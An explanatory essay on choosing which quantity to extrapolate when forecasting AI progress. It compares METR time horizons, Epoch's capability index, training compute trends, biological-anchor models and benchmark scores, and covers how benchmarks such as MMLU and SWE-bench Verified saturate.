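# Choosing which quantity to extrapolate when forecasting AI progress

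## How a trend becomes a dated forecast

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster takes a quantity that has been measured for some years, extends its trend into the future, and reads off the date at which it reaches a chosen value. Much of the public argument about when artificial intelligence will match human workers rests on such forecasts. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts extrapolation with the other common method, which is to reason from first principles such as the resources of the human brain and the supply of training data. Extrapolation is easier to check, since anyone can compare the trend line with the data. But the result depends heavily on which quantity the forecaster extends, because the same period of AI progress looks steady by some measures and explosive by others.

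The steady chart comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of AI models' ability, estimated from their results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. The best score rose from 122 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data. That is about 14 points a year. Epoch finds that the rise sped up in April 2024, but the chart still looks like a steady climb.

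The chart showing explosive growth comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. It plots each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new measurements, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at just under 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at about 12. When the vertical axis is in hours, the rise between those two models is larger than the rise from zero to Opus 4.5.

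Both charts are accurate, and they cover many of the same models. They differ in what one step up the vertical axis stands for.

### Doublings, logarithmic scales and S-curves

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every period. The speed of exponential growth is usually stated as a doubling time. A 1-hour time horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 2 hours after seven months, 4 after fourteen and 8 after twenty-one. At that rate it grows a little more than threefold each year, while a four-month doubling time would make it grow eightfold.

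On an ordinary scale, an exponential curve looks nearly flat for most of its length and then rises sharply at the right-hand edge. Where the sharp rise seems to begin depends on where the chart ends, so on a chart extended by two years, the earlier rise will look flat. A logarithmic scale avoids this by giving equal distances to equal factors, so that the step from 1 hour to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

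Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before comparing them with its own index, which puts them on a roughly straight line like the index. Index scores can also be converted into time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, extrapolates an index of this type on which the best models gain 0.55 units a year. Three more years at that rate would add 1.65 units and bring the time horizon to 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

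A quantity with a ceiling, such as a percentage score that cannot exceed 100, cannot grow exponentially for long. It usually follows a roughly S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off near the ceiling. Statisticians often model this with a logistic curve, whose early part is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

The same improvement can look small on one metric and large on another. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model in which a task consists of many independent steps and the AI must get every one right. If the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, the success rate on a ten-step task rises from about 90% to 95%, but the longest task that the AI finishes half the time grows from 69 steps to 138. The success rate is now close to its maximum of 100%, while the task length can double again. In real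 tasks an agent can notice a mistake and go back, but the model is enough to show that an AI's success rate can flatten while the length of the tasks it can finish grows exponentially.

### Five choices

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from a simple method. The forecaster extends METR's time horizon graph exponentially, guesses which time horizon would correspond to an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, and reads off the date when the trend reaches it. The group adds a good deal to this method, but even the basic version involves five separate choices.

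The target of a forecast is the event or ability it is about. In the RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish among the first existence of a capability, its deployment in products, and its measurable effects on society. Forecast dates for different targets can be decades apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even "human-level" AI has no settled meaning. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere cites a fellow forecaster who knew of at least five working definitions.

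The forecaster next chooses a metric, the quantity whose past values they will extend. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate why this choice matters with two software engineers, one who checks the AI's code every few hours and wants fewer errors in each interval, and another who wants to hand over ever longer jobs. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, because neither can do better than 100%. For the second, the expensive model stays ahead. The right metric depends on what someone wants the AI for, which cannot be determined from the data.

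The horizontal axis is nearly always calendar time, so it is easy to overlook, but it could instead be training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. As long as that holds, the two axes give the same forecast. If developers can no longer expand compute at the old rate, extrapolating against compute gives a later date than extrapolating against calendar time, which doesn't account for the slowdown.

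Spending per task is a third possibility, and METR (2026) reviews metrics that take it into account. It cites AlphaCode, a programming system that solved close to 0% of its problems at the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Scores can therefore rise over time partly because testers spend more per task.

The forecast date also depends on the shape of the curve. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic fits (a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date) for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR rejects a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because it has seen no slowdown. Without a slowdown, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a fair reason not to put a number on the ceiling, but there may still be one. *Are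 AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reuses METR's results for 15 frontier models to propose a competing hypothesis. The AI Futures Project thinks shortages of chips, energy or investment could slow the trend, while AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. The group also expects AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of any length. The time horizon would then have to become infinite at a finite date, and an exponential curve never does.

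The last choice is the threshold, the value of the metric at which the forecaster declares the target reached. METR warns against taking an 8-hour horizon to mean that AI can automate jobs with an 8-hour day. It times people who are new to the task, and its tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity and are cleaner than most paid work. The forecaster has to judge how far these differences raise the threshold, which can't be read from the trend line.

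Each of the five choices has several defensible answers, so one dataset can support many forecasts, a problem that statisticians call forking paths.

### What forecasters want from a metric

Forecasters seldom list their criteria for choosing a metric, but their reasons for picking one over another suggest five: a long record, a trend that is straight on some scale, data that will keep coming, a plausible link to what they are forecasting, and a threshold they can name.

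In practice, forecasters rely heavily on straight lines. METR researcher joelbkr writes in *Straight lines on graphs* that people usually come to trust such lines after seeing them predict better than their own guesses, and rarely through argument. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the *New York Times* has compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But the AI trend is based on much less data than that comparison suggests. joelbkr estimates that there are about 20 effective data points, too few to distinguish a trend break, where the old line stops describing new data, from ordinary noise.

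METR argues for measuring AI against human effort because a reader who has never seen the test can understand a threshold stated in human hours. If that number held steady across tasks, it would also link the trend to new tasks by predicting performance on them. An ECI score of 174 has no such meaning by itself, because Epoch sets the scale by fixing two models at 130 and 150, so only the differences between models' scores are informative.

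No available metric meets all five requirements. Sorting the metrics from those closest to the laboratory's budget to those closest to the outside world helps show why.

Developers' inputs, such as compute and money, have the longest records. According to Sarma and colleagues, the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. But the same amount of compute can yield models of very different ability, so the link to the target is weak. Compute figures are also less reliable than they look. Sempere notes that a count of operations depends on their numerical precision and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. The data are also becoming scarcer. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 selected systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every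 closed release from 2026 in the sample. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which leaves very little data for plotting one against the other.

Test results are closer to the target, and testers can give a new test to old models. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and immediately had a record going back to 2019. But tests saturate over time, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates better models from worse ones. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score.

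Real-world results, such as the revenue of AI companies or the speed-up that AI gives to workers, have the closest link to economic targets. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue "a singularly important metric". But the records are short, and nobody can measure how much faster a programmer would have worked in 2021 with a tool that did not exist. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 62 are benchmark results and four are field experiments. Real-world results can also lag. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after first adoption. A forecaster who wants to know when a capability will first exist could therefore wait a long time for economic data to show it.

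Quantities closer to real-world results are more relevant than inputs, but there is less historical data to extrapolate from. In 2025, the AI Futures Project compromised by giving some weight to revenue but building its model on time horizons, because revenue trends "change all the time" and it was unclear how much revenue would indicate human-level AI.

### From 12 hours to a working month

Once the five choices are in place, the arithmetic is short. Take the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 as the starting value, and let the threshold be a working month, about 167 hours. The time needed is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

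months = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting value)

Here 167 ÷ 12 is about 13.9, or 3.8 doublings. At the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025, those doublings would take about 27 months from the model's release in February 2026, which gives a date of May 2028. Many forecasters think the recent pace is faster. With a four-month doubling time, the doublings would take about 15 months, which gives May 2027.

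| Threshold | Doublings from 12 hours | Months, doubling every 7 | Months, doubling every 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 12 | 7 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 27 | 15 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 52 | 30 |

A mistake about the threshold has a limited effect on the forecast. If the right threshold is twice as high as the one chosen, the date is only one doubling time later. A mistake about the doubling time lengthens or shortens the entire wait proportionally. The shape of the curve matters most. On the seven-month trend, the horizon grew from 6 hours to 12 over the last seven months. A forecaster who expected it to keep growing by 6 hours every seven months would predict a wait of about 15 years for the horizon to reach a working month.

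The starting value is also uncertain. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. At a seven-month doubling time, the trend would reach a working month in 35 months from the lower figure and in 9 months from the upper one, a wider spread than the choice between the two doubling times produces. Fitting a line through many models reduces the effect of one bad measurement, but it helps less at the far end of the forecast. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the threshold in this example is about ten times that limit.

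## The case for extrapolating compute

METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. Training compute does not have this problem, because a training run ten times larger than any before it can be measured in the same way. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) argued for the metric mainly because compute is "unusually quantifiable", while the other drivers of progress, better algorithms and more data, are hard to track. OpenAI estimated compute either by multiplying the operations in a network's published design by the number of training examples, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of their capacity in use, usually assumed to be a third. For AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, the two estimates differed by less than 10%. OpenAI later extended the record back to 1959, decades before any benchmark now in use.

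Forecasters can also project compute from budgets and chip supply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the size of the largest training run in a future year from the developer's hardware spending, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. Forecasters can observe some of these inputs well in advance. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so one that opens at the end of 2028 has to be under construction by now.

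The other main argument is that compute predicts how well a model learns. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is a floor that no model can get below, and A and B are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. If a developer uses a hundred times more compute by increasing both parameters and data tenfold, the parameter term falls to 46% of its old value and the data term to 52%. A forecaster can therefore estimate the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet. But users care about what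 a model can do, and the formula does not give the loss at which a model could do a scientist's job.

### The 2018 trend line

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about tenfold growth a year. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled roughly every two years. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the new trend would stop soon.

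Growth in training compute slowed almost immediately after OpenAI charted it. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) added newer models to the chart and found less than one doubling of compute between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten in the three years before. Staying on the trend line would have required a training run about 100 times larger than that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

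One reason is that the chart ended on unusual points. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in October 2017, used so much compute that it remained the largest known run for almost four years. A line fitted to data that ends on such a point is likely to be too steep. In a dataset of 93 models up to early 2022, the doubling time since 2012 is 5.7 months, and Epoch's current figure for frontier language models since 2020 is 5.2 months. Growth remained exponential, but at about fivefold a year instead of tenfold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 250 over eight years.

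People also disagreed about what the trend meant. *On AI and Compute* reports Ryan Carey's point that the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute in these projects, so most of the growth came from larger budgets. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel noted that people usually took OpenAI's data as a reason to expect very capable systems sooner, but could easily take it as a reason to expect them later. If rising budgets paid for the progress, progress should slow when budgets stop rising.

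### How much compute is enough?

Forecasters need a compute threshold to turn a compute trend into a date. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to set one, for transformative AI. Cotra defined this as AI that would raise the world economy's growth rate from 2–3% a year to 20–30%.

Cotra started with the compute needed to train such a system using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody could measure this, so Cotra estimated it from several comparisons with biology, called "anchors". One was the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Others started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

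In the rest of the model, cheaper chips and larger budgets increase the compute a developer can buy each year, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Cotra calculated the probability for each year that the affordable compute would exceed the requirement, which gave a median date of 2052.

Two years later, Cotra (2022) moved the median to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, with a 15% probability by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The main reasons were a lower bar for what would count as transformative, the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in AI. None of these was a correction to the growth of physical compute, since the first two concern the threshold and the third concerns results.

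Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, drawing on John Crox's evaluation of a successor model by Tom Davidson. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of compute. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year, while Epoch's data showed 200%. Over six years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by about 5, and 200% growth by about 730. Effective compute (training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold.

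Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise for it directly as they could for a narrow benchmark. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and AlexNet's was an easy one. This is a weakness of effective compute in general, including in later models such as the AI Futures Project's. Training compute is a physical count, but the adjustment for algorithms depends on which test the forecaster uses to compare old and new algorithms.

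When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030. This shows how much that one input mattered, but not that the threshold was right, since no AI has yet made the world economy grow ten times faster. The threshold matters less than one might expect, because with effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, setting it ten times too low makes the forecast only about a year too early.

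Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) gets its threshold from the scaling law. Suppose a judge reads a scientific text one token at a time and has to decide whether a scientist or an AI wrote it. Each token provides a little evidence, and it provides more the further the model's loss is above the floor E. If that gap halves, the judge needs about twice as much text to be 90% sure. Once the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, the AI can write papers that pass for human work. Epoch treats this as enough to automate science, and uses the scaling law to calculate how much compute a model would need to reach that point.

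Two of the inputs come from polls of Epoch's staff. The first is how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one, for which the median guess was 53 times as much, with a range from about 10 to 290. The second is the length of text over which the AI must remain convincing, for which the 80% interval runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a plain-language explanation of the method, found that the forecast date is fairly sensitive to both. It also describes as crucial the assumption that an AI whose output is indistinguishable from a human's is equally competent.

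Epoch then projected algorithms, spending and chip prices much as Cotra had. Its page gives a median of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57% probability by 2030 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2084 or never. Convergence Analysis reports a median of 2033 from the same model. Epoch says these results do not represent its authors' overall views. The scaling law is the best-measured part of the method, but converting loss into a date requires guesses about human readers.

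### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Erdil has a different reason for preferring resources to test results. Past results are a good guide to tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but if every model fails at a task, there is no trend to extend. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do, which did not include programming, mathematics, question answering or image generation. Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made the same kind of mistake in 2024 by estimating that AI would add only 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The estimate may be reasonable for better versions of today's language models, but it leaves out everything that future systems will be the first to do.

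For such tasks, Erdil uses the human brain to estimate what resources are sufficient. Running a brain takes roughly 10^15 operations per second, and thirty years of learning take about 10^24 operations. Developers can already match both numbers and, on most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from, but they still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using far fewer than 10^45 operations, while AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total by early 2025. Erdil assumes that the discovery is equally likely at every order of magnitude in between. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the fifteen or more orders of magnitude that remain, which gives developers about a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly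 above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The 20% figure depends almost entirely on the equal-likelihood assumption, which no data supports. The thousandfold growth is also extrapolated from a compute trend. Erdil's argument is strong against forecasting from present abilities alone, but the alternative still extrapolates a trend, using compute as the metric and the brain to set the threshold.

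### When compute growth slows

Compute can also be used to correct a forecast based on another metric. Whitfill and colleagues do this for METR's time horizon. They make three assumptions:

- The time horizon depends only on effective compute.
- Algorithms improve through experiments, and the limit on experiments is compute, not the number or skill of researchers. Ideas also get harder to find, so steady improvement takes ever more experimental compute.
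- Training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research and development (R&D) compute.

Under these assumptions, training compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow in proportion to R&D compute. The constant growth of both time horizon and compute from 2019 to 2025 is then only possible if a 1% increase in effective compute always lengthened the horizon by the same percentage. The result is a simple rule:

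growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of R&D compute

The constant c comes from past data. If compute growth falls by half, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

To test this, the researchers looked at two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were trained in nearly the same way and differ mainly in the amount of compute used. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after an adjustment for models trained on an inefficient mix of parameters and data. The horizon rose by about 0.45% for each 1% increase in compute. But most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers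 call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth continues at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. If the required success rate is 80%, the delay is seven years. Delays are larger for longer tasks and higher success rates because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays grow, and AI that completes one-week tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

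The assumption about researchers matters most, since it rules out AI that speeds up AI research without extra compute. Adding human staff to the model changes little, as halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. Adding AI labour could change the result more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If those agents do useful research, algorithms could keep improving after compute growth slows. But the agents also run on compute, so a chip shortage would limit them too.

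### What training compute leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to biological anchors partly because a new paradigm could make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds that no paradigm shift that large had happened by 2026. A smaller shift in 2024 made training compute a worse indicator of a model's ability.

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training), increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most models used to get about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With these techniques, tripling the small post-training budget helped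 at least as much as tripling the large pre-training budget. In Epoch's example, they let a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match one built without them on $200 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

This broke the pattern in OpenAI's models. Each full generation of GPT had used about 100 times more compute than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to keep up. Epoch concludes that GPT-5 probably used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it at tasks such as coding and search. The exact amounts are uncertain. Epoch's $200 million is only an illustration, and a note to the same article puts GPT-4.5's training cost slightly below the $500 million or so for xAI's Grok 4. The conclusion that GPT-5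 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is more reliable than any estimate of how much less.

OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company was using more compute overall even as the training compute of its newest model fell. Across the industry, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. Anyone extrapolating from the largest runs was therefore tracking different models from the ones at the top of the benchmarks.

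Epoch expected this to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon match pre-training compute, and developers would then have to expand the whole budget again. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Inference, the computation used to run a model, is a more lasting problem. On some reasoning benchmarks, giving a model 100 times more inference compute raises its score from about 20% to 80%, with no change in its training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Most of the R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the final training run is a small part of the total.

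Even the definition of training compute has become unclear. Epoch asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data. Counting operations also misses improvements in hardware. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision type common in AI, grew 2.6-fold.

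Developers have stopped publishing their training compute. Epoch had compute estimates for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023, and data on closed models are now much sparser, as Costa's audit also found. When developers report no details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark performance. That is reasonable for a database, but if a forecaster uses those estimates to show that compute predicts performance, the argument is circular. Other forecasters have to guess, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* lists a run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations as "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5.

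### The newest figures

As data on individual models have become scarce, Epoch has put more work into tracking chips, data centres and each company's total compute.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | 4× | 6 months |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
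| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5× | 1.7 years |

The first row is the direct successor to OpenAI's 2018 trend, with a 90% interval from 4× to 6×. It is also the least certain guide to the present. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges having few data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The figures for chips and companies are more current. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Growth in chip sales has slowed from about sixfold in 2023.

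The compute used by training runs and leading companies can grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while. Developers can train for longer. Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and the trend reaches that limit around 2027. Companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have around 80% within five years.

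After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Sustaining fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling the industry's capital spending, already approaching $1 trillion, every year. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It still expects progress to continue, since chips will keep improving and companies can train new models with the compute they have.

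The slowdown matters for any forecast that reaches 2030. Four years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by 625, while four years of 2.5-fold annual growth, the current rate for chip sales, would multiply it by only 39. The difference is a factor of 16, or about 21 months of growth at the faster rate.

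## The case for benchmark scores, and what happens near the maximum

Unlike training compute, which is an input, a benchmark score records how a model performed on a set of tasks. From August 2024 to early 2026, the standard test of AI programming was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a project's code and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a problem counts as solved only if the changed code passes tests that the model never sees.

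Such a benchmark is cheap to repeat, because the problems are public and a computer does the marking. Comparing AI with human effort costs far more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that timing programmers on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000. Forecasts of benchmark scores can also be settled with little argument. It is easy to check whether some model has scored 90% on SWE-bench Verified by a given date, whereas people can disagree for years about whether AI has reached human level. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes forecasts of this kind for SWE-bench Verified and two other tests of AI agents.

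Benchmark scores still leave some room for argument. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, in February 2026 the institute upgraded the software through which models take the test and raised the limits on how much text they could process. The same models then scored significantly higher. Epoch also leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 problems for GPT-5. A forecast therefore has to specify who will run the test and how.

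### Percentages and the logit

Suppose the best score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A forecaster could add two percentage points every year, double the score every year, or draw a straight line on the logit scale.

| Year | Adding 2 points | Doubling | Straight line in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
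| 5 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | 128% | 60% |

Doubling gives an impossible score in the sixth year. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* finds the same problem in a published chart with an exponential curve fitted to scores from about 12% to 94%. The eight newest models all fell on the same side of the curve. A straight line in percentage points would probably have fitted better, since an S-shaped curve is nearly straight in the middle. But a straight line becomes inaccurate towards both ends of the S-curve, and in the table it misses almost the entire rise.

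The logit of a score p, written as a fraction, is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The expression inside the logarithm is the odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed. A model scoring 2% solves one problem for every 49 it fails, and a model scoring 4% solves one for every 24, so the odds roughly double between those scores. They also roughly double between 10% and 19%. These rises are similar in logits, at 0.71 and 0.75, although the first is two percentage points and the second is nine. Near the maximum, going from 90% to 95% also roughly doubles the odds.

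Equal steps in logits correspond to equal steps in ability if the chance of solving a problem follows a logistic curve as ability rises and the problems are all about equally hard. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls the second condition a simplifying assumption, and real tests mix easy and hard problems. *General capability*, an essay on the scales used to measure AI, objects that other S-shaped curves fit benchmark data just as well and would space the models differently. The logit keeps a forecast between 0% and 100%, but it doesn't measure how much a given gain is worth. The essay points out that the last fraction of a percent might be all that counts for an autopilot, while any success at all could be transformative for scientific breakthroughs.

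*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* goes further and advises against extending trend lines on such tests. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems, which could come from a general advance in mathematics or from one skill that solves 60 similar problems. The essay accepts benchmarks for ranking models loosely and for tracking whether AI can yet do a particular thing. Its advice against extrapolation is fair for forecasters who use the score to predict something else, though it seems too strict for those forecasting the score itself.

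Forecasters also need to know a benchmark's real minimum and maximum scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, a model that guesses among the four answers gets 25%. Epoch AI corrects for guessing on one of its indices by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the difference between the maximum and the guessing rate. The same correction would change GPT-2's MMLU score from 32.4% to about 10%, and GPT-3's from 43.9% to 25%.

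Near the top, the logit difference between two scores depends heavily on the assumed maximum. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. After correcting for guessing, the difference is 0.17 logits if the highest possible score is 100%, but 0.45 if it is 93%. The logit is infinite at 0% or 100%, so *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark results, first moves such scores slightly away from those limits.

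### How a test saturates

Once every leading model solves a problem, it no longer helps to rank them. This happens to easy problems first, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the share of informative problems shrinks as models improve. The same advance in ability also becomes harder to see in the score as the score nears its maximum. On a 500-problem test, a model that doubles its odds of success solves 83 more problems if it starts at 50%, 12 more if it starts at 95%, and only two or three more if it starts at 99%.

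Faulty questions set a limit below 100%, because a model that answers correctly loses the point if the answer key is wrong. Lee reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, which makes a score much above 93% impossible without cheating. As models approach that limit, faulty questions make up a growing share of the questions they still fail.

Leaked answers, by contrast, can raise scores. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the test's problems and solutions. A model can then gain points from memory, even on faulty problems, where knowing the expected answer is the only way to pass. The effects of faulty problems and leaks do not cancel out predictably, because models differ in what they have memorised.

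As scores approach a benchmark's maximum, eventually nobody can say with confidence which model is better, because the percentage-point differences between models shrink faster than the standard error (the typical error from having a limited number of problems). On a 500-problem test, the standard error falls from 2.2 percentage points at a score of 50% to 0.4 at 99%, but in logits it is five times larger at 99% than at 50%. Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, and Lee thinks differences this small could be random noise. Developers have stopped reporting MMLU scores, so forecasters get no new MMLU data.

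### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix the original SWE-bench of 2023, which had vague problem descriptions and hidden tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three people checking each one, and kept 500. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of those 500 still contained errors.

Between roughly August 2025 and February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the test were responsible, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

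- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description did not mention. One problem required a function to be called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. The human programmer had fixed three issues at once, for instance, and the description covered only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

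These percentages do not apply to the whole test, because OpenAI had picked problems that were hard for o3. They amount to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84%, so the slowdown near 80% looked like a sign that scores were approaching a ceiling.

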